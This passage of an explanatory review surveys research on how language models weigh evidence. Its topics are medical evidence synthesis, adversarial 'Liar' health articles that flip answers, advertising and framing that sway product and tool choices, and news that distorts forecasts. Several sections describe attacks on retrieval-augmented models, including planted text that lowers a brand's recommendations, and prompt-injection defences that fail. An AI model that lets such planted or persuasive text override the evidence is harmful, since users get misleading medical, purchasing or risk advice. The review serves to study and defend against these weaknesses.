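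The models received the same 329 articles that the reviewers had used, 114 in full and the rest as abstracts. They didn't search for studies themselves, so we don't need to correct the comparison for which studies an agent opened. Polzak and colleagues kept a question only if the studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' calculation.

Of the 25 models tested, which ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Both figures have a margin of error of about six points. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4%. Three clinicians who worked from the same material, at about ten minutes per question, averaged 71.7%. But they answered only 20 questions each, so chance alone could move that average by about eleven points in either direction. Their lead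 over the best models is plausible but not firmly established.

Some errors were in formatting. The scoring accepted only an exact match, so DeepSeek V3 lost a point for putting the correct answer, "lower", in bold. Several models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time. But even among valid answers, only 58.1% were correct on average.

Accuracy rose substantially as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and much less beyond that. Reasoning had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than R1, its reasoning counterpart, but training on R1's output raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 49.2% to 58.0%. Extra training on medical material usually lowered accuracy.

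Accuracy also tended to fall as the studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Across all models, it averaged 50.4% on questions with only abstracts and 29.8% on questions with only full articles, but these were different questions, and the second group may have been harder. When Polzak and colleagues compared full texts with abstracts on the same questions, DeepSeek R1 was 4.8 points more accurate with full texts, while one medical model was 24.8 points more accurate with abstracts alone.

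All 25 models are now well behind the leading ones, so the kinds of error they made are more useful than their scores, which are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

### Too little doubt, and too little arithmetic

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. Their accuracy rose steadily with the certainty reviewers assigned to the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident and lack scepticism toward low-quality findings.

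In one of Polzak and colleagues' examples, a trial of the drug doxepin in people with Parkinson's disease and insomnia reported a statistically significant drop in fatigue, but the reviewers considered its 12 patients too few to support a conclusion. DeepSeek R1 answered that fatigue was lower and did not mention the number of patients. None of the 24 models that produced usable answers got this question right. Polzak and colleagues suggest that the style of scientific papers may sway models too easily, although they did not test this by changing the style.

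Another question was about a study that compared daily COVID-19 testing in schools with ten days of isolation. The ratio of symptomatic infection rates was 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff had no test data. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". But the interval is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or a fifth more, so the study does not show that the two policies are equivalent. A model that made the same mistake when ranking risks would rate a poorly studied danger as small.

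Other errors went in the opposite direction. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. No trial found a significant difference on its own, but pooling them gave a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The reviewers concluded that continuous compressions improved survival, while a model that compared the three verdicts answered "no difference". More scepticism would not have helped. The model needed to combine the numbers instead of counting the verdicts, as with the large trial and the three small ones.

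The overall score mixes these two failures, so it cannot show how much weight a model gives to a weak study. The link between accuracy and certainty cannot show this either, because the right answer is more often "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" when the evidence is poor. A model that avoided those answers would do worse on poor evidence even if it gave weak studies less weight than strong ones. A direct test would keep the reported results fixed and change only the quality of the studies, for example by turning a blinded trial of 2,000 patients into an unblinded trial of 20.

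The models also did more than count how many studies supported each answer. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.5% of questions when every study, read alone, supported the reviewers' answer. When no study did, it was still right on 41.2%, whereas a model that only counted studies would have scored close to zero. These figures are rough because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported, and clinicians agreed with its judgements only 74% of the time.

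### Health questions with misleading documents

Cochrane's reviewers choose which studies to include, but a web search also returns pages that are wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models such pages along with 49 questions about treatments, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Human assessors had already labelled web documents for each question as helpful if they were credible, useful and in agreement with the medical consensus, and as harmful if they contradicted it.

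The researchers added misleading articles that language models had generated in six ways. Some were rewordings of harmful pages, and others were helpful pages with the facts reversed. The most damaging kind, which the researchers call "Liar" documents, were articles a model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical consensus on the general health questions, with neutral wording and at most one document in the input.

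| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | "Liar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

GPT-4.1 answered almost nine in ten questions correctly, but a single invented article per question was enough to reverse nearly all of those answers. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this effect to the articles' fluent and confident prose, though they did not measure fluency. Relevance could also explain it. A model wrote each "Liar" article from the question itself, so the article probably addressed the question more directly than an ordinary web page would. That fits the finding of Wan and colleagues that relevance influences models more than style does.

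Amirshahi and colleagues tested how far a helpful document can offset a misleading one by giving GPT-4.1 both. On general health questions whose wording leaned toward the right answer, the model scored 92.5% with no documents and 1.7% with a misleading "Liar" article alone. Adding a helpful document raised the score to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. The helpful document therefore recovered less than half of the loss, and the model did far better with no documents than with both. Their claim that helpful evidence minimises the impact of misleading content overstates these results.

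Helpful documents protected the model when they were in the majority. GPT-4.1 often scored 100% with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones. With eight passages from "Liar" articles and two helpful ones, it scored 4.35% on general health questions, even when the wording favoured the right answer. The majority always came first in the input, so its position may also have affected the scores. But order had made little difference in the tests with paired documents, which suggests that the number of passages mattered more than their order.

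An ordinary automatic ranker raised the share of misleading text given to the model. The collection held six generated, misleading articles for every helpful document, and these articles made up about 77% of the general health documents. After the ranker chose the ten most relevant passages for each question, they made up about 94%. With those passages, GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutrally worded questions correctly. Few real searches would start from a collection with such a high proportion of misleading articles.

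The models resisted misleading documents better on COVID-19 questions than on general health questions. With a harmful document, GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% on COVID-19 and GPT-5 scored 80.2%, about twice their scores on general health. Without documents, GPT-4.1 scored 86.3% on COVID-19, slightly less than on general health, so its better resistance did not come from knowing more of the answers beforehand. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models harder against well-known misinformation. That could have made the models more confident in answers they already had, so that changing those answers took more evidence. The documents also came from different sources, with those on COVID-19 taken from news sites and the others from the wider web.

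This experiment varies whether a document is right, which is different from how well its author supports the claim. A helpful page may state the consensus without data, and a harmful one may cite a real but poor study. The results therefore show how readily models adopt what they read, but not that models prefer commentary to evidence.

An experiment on academic articles about COVID-19 treatments provides little evidence on whether models discount weak studies. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, sorted 1,117 articles by the words that tend to occur together. One group promoted hydroxychloroquine and similar disputed drugs, and another used seemingly rigorous statistics to make such treatments look effective. When four models received passages from the first group, the average similarity between their answers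 and that group's texts rose from 0.80 to 0.87. But the prompt restricted the models to the passages provided, and none came from an opposing group. Similarity is also a poor measure of agreement, because an answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine uses much of the same vocabulary as one that recommends it.

### When the criteria are explicit

Models do well on the parts of a review that have written criteria. When Wang and colleagues gave four models from 2024 a review's aims and entry requirements and asked whether a given study qualified, the models were right 73% to 81% of the time. Bobrovitz (2025) reports in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* that a more complete system, otto-SR, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two that the original reviewers had probably missed.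 Its pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. These successes are in selecting and combining studies, which is only part of grading them. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) adds that such reports rarely come with safeguards that others can verify.

Judging the quality of a study is harder. Wang and colleagues also asked models to find the sentences in a paper relevant to each kind of bias. Claude 3 Opus found 55.4% of the relevant points for selection bias but only 11.0% for reporting bias. Papers usually describe how researchers assigned patients to groups, but readers may be able to detect selective reporting only by comparing the paper with the trial's registered plan.

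In one prompt, Polzak and colleagues told each model to record the design and size of every study, grade it on a scale from reviews of trials down to expert opinion, and answer from those summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and the models still did worse on low-certainty evidence. The scale may have been unsuitable because it mostly separates trials from other designs. Cochrane's reviewers rely mainly on trials, so many of the studies behind a question would have received similar grades. The summaries may also have left out details that the models needed.

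Worked examples gave mixed results. Three examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2%, but that model had often failed to give a valid answer, so the examples may only have helped it follow the answer format. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose by 5.5 points, and DeepSeek V3's fell by 4.9.

A model can sometimes apply the right standard without being told to. In a trial of 87 premature infants, two babies in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 cited the small trial and the few cases, and answered "uncertain effect". It was the only model to answer correctly.

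Even a model that notices a weakness may not allow for it in its conclusion. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give too much credit to multiple reports of the same trial, even when they recognise the connection. One of the paper's prompts tells the model to group the reports by trial before judging the claim, and not to count them as independent studies.

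## Product rankings: the same facts in a different presentation

Medical studies differ in quality and in how they are written, so it is hard to tell which difference influenced a model. Researchers who study product recommendations can separate the two by keeping a product's specifications fixed, rewriting the text around them and checking whether the ranking changes. A model that ranks on the specifications alone should give the same order every time.

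### FramingBench

When someone asks a model for the best magnesium supplement, the answer often draws on comparison articles, whose writers use editorial techniques meant to sway human buyers. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which Alhamoud presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether those techniques also sway models. Its test, FramingBench, covers 19 influence techniques from research on communication and advertising, 10 kinds of consumer product and 7 models.

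It checks for invariance. If d is an article, T(d) is a rewrite that keeps every specification, and R is the ranking a model produces from a text, then the model passes when

R(T(d)) = R(d)

Suppose an article compares two supplements, one with 200 mg of magnesium per tablet at $12 a bottle and another with 150 mg at $15. A rewrite might call the first a "budget fallback" and the second "the one we keep coming back to". The ranking should stay the same because the rewrite doesn't change any of the four numbers.

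All seven models failed, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, which are now some way behind the leading models. The most effective technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. The size of that effect depends on where the product would have ranked anyway. Chance alone would put it first 20% of the time among five evenly matched products, and half the time between two.

Some failures of the invariance test may not be mistakes. A person who asks for "the best" supplement hasn't said what counts as good. A reviewer who has tried ten of them may know something that isn't in the specifications, so it is reasonable to give the reviewer's verdict some weight. The test counts any such weight as an error, so it matters which kinds of wording change a model's ranking and whether they carry any information.

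### Praise that makes no checkable claim

AI agents often pick their tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from public directories where each provider describes its own product. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested four kinds of praise one at a time: superlatives ("world-class"), outcome claims ("Leave your users delighted"), authority (a recommendation from well-known software architects) and social proof (popularity among developers). In every trial, a model read a user's request and two listings, and had to choose one tool.

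The first round of experiments was exploratory. The table shows how far each model's choices differed from an even split when one listing included a single kind of praise. A score of +50 means the model chose the praised tool every time.

| Kind of praise | DeepSeek-V3 | o4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +43 | +49 | +50 | −2 |
| Outcome claims | +11 | +47 | +31 | +3 |
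| Authority | +32 | +24 | +29 | 0 |
| Social proof | +11 | +21 | +16 | +1 |

Claude barely responded to any of the four, but it chose a full sales description over a neutral one in 68% of trials. The full description was longer and hinted at what the tool could do, so Claude may have been reacting to those differences rather than to the praise. Wang also picked domains where earlier runs had shown large effects, so the effect sizes in the table are less trustworthy than the differences between models.

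For the second round, Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, matched the lengths of the listings and used a script to keep numbers, units and capability words out of the praise. Wang tested only two small models. Superlatives raised the praised tool's share of choices by 31 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 39 for GPT-5.4-mini. Social proof added 18 and 16 points respectively, authority 7 and 24, and outcome claims only 6 and 4. Outcome claims had a much larger effect in the first round, perhaps because they included words like "fastest", which sound like statements about performance.

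All four kinds together added about 43 points. On domains that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, the combination still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect there, although the set was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

A checkable specification, such as a forecast grid of 9 km for a weather tool, did about as well as one superlative. Wang concludes that the models gave checkable claims no extra weight. But the rival listing gave no grid size, so a model couldn't use the figure to judge which tool was better. The trials in which one tool couldn't do the job are more informative.

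Neither small model ever chose the praised tool if it did not cover the region or language in the request. If the tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when the user had a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB, choosing the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. When the task was to email 120 people and the weaker tool could reach only three, praise raised the error rate from 0% to 20%. Wang suspects that praise causes more errors when the comparison requires converting units or the shortfall is small, though six applications are too few to establish this.

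List order mattered even more than praise. Given two identical listings, both small models chose the first more often, by 72 points, while Claude chose the second more often. Wang therefore ran every trial in both orders.

### What a phrase is worth in money

Once a model chooses the praised option every time, the choice rate can't show whether a different phrase would pull harder. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, got round this by putting a price on each phrase. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and then raised that product's price in steps up to 26%. The phrase's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model no longer favours the product:

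price-equivalent = smallest g such that P(model chooses the product at premium g) ≤ 1/2

If a model keeps choosing $130 headphones with a "best-selling" claim until they cost $17 more than the matching pair, the claim has a price-equivalent of about 13%. Buecheler and colleagues found this value for GPT-4o, an older model that served as their reference. Here are four of its results for headphones:

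| Added wording | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 72% | 22.3% |

The last row is the purest case of framing, which changes the presentation but not the facts. Both sentences describe the same return rate, so the choice between them should not affect the ranking, but for GPT-4o the sentence about satisfied buyers offset a premium of about $29 on $130 headphones. For coffee machines, the effect exceeded the test's 26% limit. Restating a rating on a different scale or swapping a percentage for a fraction had no effect on headphones and almost none on coffee machines. GPT-4o's rankings were evidently affected by the mention of satisfied buyers much more than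 by a change of numerical format.

Endorsements and sales figures are harder to judge because they carry some information if true. GPT-4o also responded to their relevance, rather than simply deferring to official-sounding language. A recommendation from "audio experts" gave a coffee machine a 1.9% boost, while one from experts in the right field gave a 21.6% boost.

Techniques that persuade people seem to transfer unevenly to models when their effect is measured in price, although Alhamoud concludes that they transfer "reliably". The stock warning was worth at most 2% in price on any of the six models that Buecheler and colleagues compared, and Claude Sonnet avoided the product that carried it, choosing it only 19% of the time at equal price. The gain or loss wording was worth 7.6% to Claude Sonnet, 1.6% to GPT-4o mini and nothing to Llama-3.3-70B. When the techniques do transfer, they affect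 people far less than AI agents, as the MIT Media Lab found when it varied prices, ratings and nudges in online shops.

Price-equivalents are a poor way to rank models by gullibility, because they combine the effect of a phrase with the model's sensitivity to price. For Claude Sonnet, an expert endorsement had a price-equivalent of just 1.6%, yet the model chose the endorsed product at least three-quarters of the time when prices were equal. The price-equivalent was low because the model is very sensitive to price. The exact figures also change by several points when the question is worded differently, and each category had only six pairs of products.

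### Why warnings do little

Developers have defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document, such as an order to rank a certain product first. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* reports that these defences are largely ineffective against framing. *PARSE* (2026), which concerns attacks on agents in professional settings, describes several of these defences. One puts markers around retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions, another repeats the user's original task after the document, and a third uses a separate model to screen text for unsafe content.

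All three check for something out of place, or help the model do so. A comparison article that calls one supplement "the clear winner" has nothing out of place. It contains no instructions, breaks no safety rule, and is the kind of document the user wanted the model to read. Marking it as retrieved text gives the model no new information about where it came from and doesn't settle how much its adjectives should count.

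Warning the model helps a little. In Wang's exploratory experiments, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners shifted only one of five models, Claude, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label worked better, lowering the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five, though most models still chose that tool more often than its rival. Labels were also insufficient in a medical test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases, where a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6% (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). Speculative articles about dangers seldom carry any label.

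### Removing the language and stating the criteria

*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* proposes two remedies that worked better. One is to sanitise documents by removing editorial language before the model reads them. The other is for users to state the criteria on which they want the products compared.

Wang's trials with numerical limits show how much sanitising helps. The table gives the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool that could do the job, with and without praise in the weaker tool's listing, and with the limits written in sentences or in separate labelled fields.

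| Format | Without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84% | 49% |
| Labelled fields | 88% | 75% |

Nano could compare the numbers well enough in ordinary sentences, so its errors came mostly from the praise next to them. Removing the praise from the sentences recovered 35 points, and also moving the limits into fields added only four more. When the praise stayed, moving the limits into fields recovered 26 points. Wang did this breakdown after seeing the data. For GPT-5.4-mini, the fields alone made no detectable difference, and the improvement came from removing the sales text.

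Deciding what to remove is difficult. *PARSE* points out that automatic paraphrasing, another common defence, rewrites both legitimate and manipulative language about authority. "Doctors swear by it" and "the doctors did not know which patients had the drug" both mention doctors, but the second is a reason to trust a trial, so a sanitiser that deleted it would leave the model worse informed.

Stating criteria avoids that problem because it leaves the documents intact. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested several prompts after text planted in the retrieved documents had reduced a brand's chances of recommendation. Claude Opus's recommendations partly recovered, mainly because one prompt told it to judge products on battery life, water resistance, price and other listed specifications. Telling it to ignore the planted text helped less. The MIT Media Lab similarly found that agents treated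 a user's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. Stated preferences therefore give users strong influence over the ranking, but users can misuse it. A model that follows "cheapest" as a hard rule may pass over a far better product that costs a dollar more.

### How criteria enter a comparison

When a user states a priority but no criterion for judging it, the model has to supply one. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and the other on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. One version of the prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth, another to long-term resilience, and a third gave no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 reports in all.

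Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it. But under the growth priority, the four OpenAI reports that named a stronger company all named Microsoft, because they weighed growth against risk or predictability. The two Anthropic reports that named one both named Alphabet, because it was growing faster. Both readings of "growth" are defensible, and both would have passed a check on whether the report addressed growth.

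All nine reports that named a winner on resilience chose Microsoft, but their reasons partly differed. The OpenAI reports cited its lower exposure to economic and advertising downturns, and the Anthropic reports cited its credit ratings. A credit rating grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, which may not be what someone worried about a recession has in mind. Neither agent asked the user what resilience meant. In one run, the Anthropic agent searched specifically for the companies' credit ratings, cited a page that listed them and based its judgement on them. That page could not have suggested the criterion, which was already in the search query, but an earlier search result might have.

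These are small numbers from one question on one day, and the agents differed in their tools as well as their models. But they show that two competent reports can reverse a ranking while agreeing on all the facts. They also suggest why persuasive articles can influence a ranking. An article that praises one supplement for its purity offers both a criterion and a verdict, and a model that hasn't been told how to compare supplements may adopt both. The instruction "Rank these by milligrams per dollar" leaves much less room for that than "find the best value".

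### From products to dangers

Someone who asks for a ranking of dangers is in much the same position as the shopper. There are several options, each with its own attributes, and the search returns texts written to make readers worry about one of them. "Most serious" is a priority, like "growth", rather than a criterion, like "expected loss per year", so a model could take it to mean the largest possible loss, the highest probability or the least preparation.

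Changing the framing while preserving the facts also changes models' decisions outside shopping. Models are highly susceptible on *FRAGILE*, a benchmark of moral reasoning, medical triage and legal judgment that varies how vividly a case is told, among other things. The essay about the port city's flood barrier differs from the loss tables in its vividness. The benchmark's scoring guide, in *Framing Matters* (2026), penalises a rewrite only for inventing or omitting facts, and treats a change in how near an event seems as framing. But how soon a danger may arrive can directly affect its probability this year, so a test on dangers would have to hold the time horizon fixed.

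An unsupported hazard can also affect a product ranking directly. In one example from *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a listing for vitamin B12 patches described them as free of an ingredient the researchers had made up. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated the ingredient as "a substance linked to liver injury" and moved the patches from fifth place to last out of seven, on the grounds that mentioning the substance would alarm consumers. This is a single output from a small model, and the claim lowered the rank of the product it was meant to promote.

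Wang's results on numerical limits are probably the most relevant to a risk ranking, because probability and loss are both numbers and reports rarely give them in matching units. A report may give the chance of a flood as one in fifty years and the chance of a barrier failure as 0.01% a year. If praise can keep a small model from noticing the difference between 5 MB and 2 GB, a gripping scenario might keep it from noticing the difference between those two rates. No one has tested this, and a stronger model may well convert the rates easily.

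The analogy weakens where a number is missing altogether. In the product experiments the specifications are on the page, so a model that ignores the adjectives still has something to rank on. The essay about the flood barrier has no probability in it. Here is what would remain of the port city's documents after a sanitiser had reduced them to fields:

| Danger | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens |
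|---|---|---|
| Flood | 2% | $50m |
| Cyberattack | 10% | $5m |
| Barrier disabled during a storm | not stated | $500m |

Sanitising helps by exposing the missing figure that the essay's prose had hidden. Neither sanitising nor asking for a ranking by expected loss provides that figure, so the model must search for one, offer a guess labelled as such, or leave the barrier out of the ranking. It might instead supply a probability without saying so, as the research agents did with their own criteria, and the essay may be the only thing it has read on the subject.

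Invariance is also too strict a standard when documents differ in substance. If the essay reveals that the whole barrier depends on one unprotected network, that new fact about how easily an attack could succeed should be able to raise the danger's rank. A fair test would give a model two versions of the essay with the same facts, one plain and one dramatic, and measure how far the ranking moves. The test could be even simpler with the flood records. "One year in fifty had a flood" and "forty-nine years in fifty had none" give the same base rate, and they differ in the same way as the two sentences about returned headphones.

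## Forecasts: what news coverage does to a probability

Researchers can check a forecast against what happens, unlike a claim that one magnesium supplement is the best. They can ask a model for a probability before and after it reads the news, then see which was closer to the outcome. Over enough questions, this shows whether retrieved coverage improves the model's estimates of risk, at least for events that researchers can score, which excludes dangers such as human extinction.

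### Scoring a probability

Suppose one model puts the chance of an event at 55% and another puts it at 95%. Both predict that it will happen, so a count of right answers treats them alike, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, keeps the difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.15 for an event that does not happen scores 0.15² = 0.0225, while a forecast of 0.85 for the same event scores 0.85² = 0.7225, about 32 times as much. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

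A score means little without a comparison. If 15% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 0.15 every time scores 0.0225 on the events that don't happen and 0.7225 on those that do:

0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225 = 0.1275

A model that reads the news and scores worse than 0.1275 on those questions would have scored better by giving the base rate every time.

### Ten snippets of news

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025. The questions came from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet implies a probability. Each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence, once from the question alone and once with up to ten news snippets that predated the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with news.

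| Category | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40 → 68 | 56 → 60 | 47 → 59 |
| Sports | 60 → 56 | 52 → 56 | 52 → 59 |
| Politics | 72 → 68 | 64 → 72 | 67 → 68 |
| Geopolitics | 88 → 76 | 84 → 84 | 85 → 80 |
| Technology | 72 → 64 | 68 → 68 | 68 → 58 |
| Entertainment | 64 → 44 | 52 → 56 | 63 → 49 |

Across all categories, news barely changed the average accuracy, which went from 64% to 62%. GPT-5, the strongest of the four models, did not lose accuracy in any category.

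Each category had only 25 questions, so one answer is worth four percentage points. With news, GPT-4.1 got seven more finance questions right and five fewer entertainment questions. Even if news changed exactly five entertainment answers, all for the worse, chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in sixteen. The finance result is somewhat stronger evidence, and all four models improved on finance, though they answered the same 25 questions.

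Accuracy is the safer measure here, because some of the paper's Brier scores cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its reported Brier score is 0.40. Each right answer scores at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The calculation may have used the model's confidence in No as its probability of Yes.

### Rumours and recent headlines

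Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning to see how news misled them. In rumour overweighting, a model treats speculation or an unconfirmed report as conclusive. In recency bias, it gives the latest news too much weight relative to the longer record.

Their example of rumour overweighting is a question from April 2025 about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They report that a model without news predicted No with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the slow pace of policy. With news, it predicted Yes with 65% confidence, because headlines described a rise to 150% as "likely". The tariffs did not pass 150%, so the prediction made without news was correct.

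In the less dramatic transcript in the paper's appendix, the model answers No both times, but its probability of Yes rises from 0.12 to 0.42. Its Brier score worsens sharply, from 0.014 to 0.176, though a count of right answers would show no change. Part of the rise was justified, because the snippets also reported that tariffs had already reached 125% or even 145%, which made it more likely that they would pass 150%. A single case can't show how much of the rise came from rumour.

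The example of recency bias is similarly mixed. On 11 June 2025, a model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 two days later. After reading that the index was near 6,000 and that analysts had raised their targets, it raised its forecast to 54%. The index fell short of 6,050. The model had made its first forecast without the index's current level, and had estimated a 50% to 65% chance if the index was already at 6,000, so learning the level was a good reason to raise the forecast. But 54% was too high, because the index falls nearly as often as it rises over two days, so the chance of a 0.8% rise must be well below 50%.

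Reddit provides a clearer case of models treating commentary as evidence. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open-weight models 216 questions from a prediction market and an archive of Reddit posts, limited to those written before each market closed. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight models, but it made forecasts on entertainment questions worse. Nearly all of those questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all resolved No. Without retrieval, the models stayed close to that base rate and were usually right, but with it they counted fans' excitement about a coming release as evidence for Yes.

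Across the eight models with detailed logs, retrieval spoiled 31 more entertainment answers than it fixed. In sports, where posts discussed concrete facts, it fixed 16 more than it spoiled. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the archive strongly supported the eventual outcome, so the test should have favoured retrieval.

### Higher probabilities after retrieval

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how ordinary news affects the forecasts of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B. They used 500 questions with known outcomes and 17.4 million news articles. Only 15% of the events in the questions happened. For each question, the system retrieved 20 articles from the preceding 60 days, rated their relevance, summarised up to ten of the most relevant and took the median of five forecasts.

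| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, with news | 0.49 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, with news and a cautious prompt | 0.39 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with news | 0.48 | 0.226 |
| Always answering 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.127 |
| Market prices | not given | 0.074 |

Both models overestimated the chances before they read anything, and reading news made them overestimate more. With news, Qwen scored no better than someone who answers 0.5 to every question.

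News slightly improved the order of the forecasts. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, Qwen gave the event that happened the higher probability 71% of the time without news and 72% with it. For Hermes, the figure rose from 72% to 75%. The order matters for ranking dangers because adding the same amount to every probability would not change the ranking.

The increase varied between questions. The mean forecast was 0.20 when the system had no articles and 0.46 when it had three to five. Events that are about to happen may attract more coverage, which would justify some of that gap. But when Lu and Zhang had Qwen forecast from each article separately and took the median, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, which suggests that seeing many articles together raises the forecast by itself. A danger might therefore rank higher simply because more people had written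 about it.

The cautious prompt told Qwen to rely heavily on base rates, to discount speculative or single-source reports, and not to treat coverage of a possibility as evidence that it would happen. With this prompt the Brier score fell to 0.184, which was still worse than with no news at all. The prompt can't be credited with the whole improvement, because this version of the system also kept fewer and more relevant articles, five at most. The prompt also stated that most questions of this kind resolve No. That was true of these 500 questions, but the same hint would make forecasts worse on a set where most of the events happen.

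### Neutral articles and repeated runs

A model's forecast can change even when its input stays the same, because its output is partly random. Lu and Zhang measured this variation, called the noise floor, by running each forecaster twice on the same input. Qwen's two forecasts for the same question differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5 between runs. If adding one article appears to raise a single forecast from 0.20 to 0.25, the change could easily be noise.

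An average over many questions can reveal much smaller effects, because random rises and falls largely cancel. Over 500 questions, noise of this size should move the average forecast by well under 0.01.

Adding any relevant text might also raise a forecast, whatever the text argues. To separate the two effects, Lu and Zhang added five neutral control documents per question, articles on the topic that gave equal weight to both outcomes. Mean forecasts rose by 0.036 for Qwen, 0.070 for Qwen with the cautious prompt and 0.029 for Hermes, and all three Brier scores got worse. The effect of an article's argument is what remains:

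effect of the argument = mean forecast with one-sided articles − mean forecast with neutral articles

Suppose a model's estimated probability of an attack on the barrier, averaged over many runs, is 0.10. A dramatic essay raises it to 0.22, and a neutral article about the barrier raises it to 0.15. The essay's argument then accounts for 0.07 of the 0.12 rise, since the neutral article raises the estimate by 0.05.

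An article that gives equal weight to both outcomes may not be neutral about a rare event, because it implies that the odds are even. This could explain part of the rise in Lu and Zhang's control. A better control for a rare danger might describe the barrier and its operators without discussing whether anyone will attack it.

False articles that argued for one outcome shifted forecasts much more than the neutral control did, and by almost the same amount regardless of which publisher they were attributed to.

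### One headline or a month of them

News about a danger usually builds up over weeks. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, examined how small open-weight models revise a forecast as news arrives. They matched questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news items, making 1,613 pairs, and asked each model for a probability before and after the news. They compared the model's change with the change in the site's crowd forecast over the same period, because a final outcome doesn't show how much one news item should have changed the forecast. If the crowd went from 60% to 65% and the model from 60% to 55%, the model moved the wrong way.

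Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models changed their forecasts too little, and their probabilities were further from the crowd's after the news than before. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time when it read just the latest item and 44% when it read all the news to date. One larger model also wrongly answered "up" more often when the crowd had not moved, 221 times with a single item and 278 times with accumulated news.

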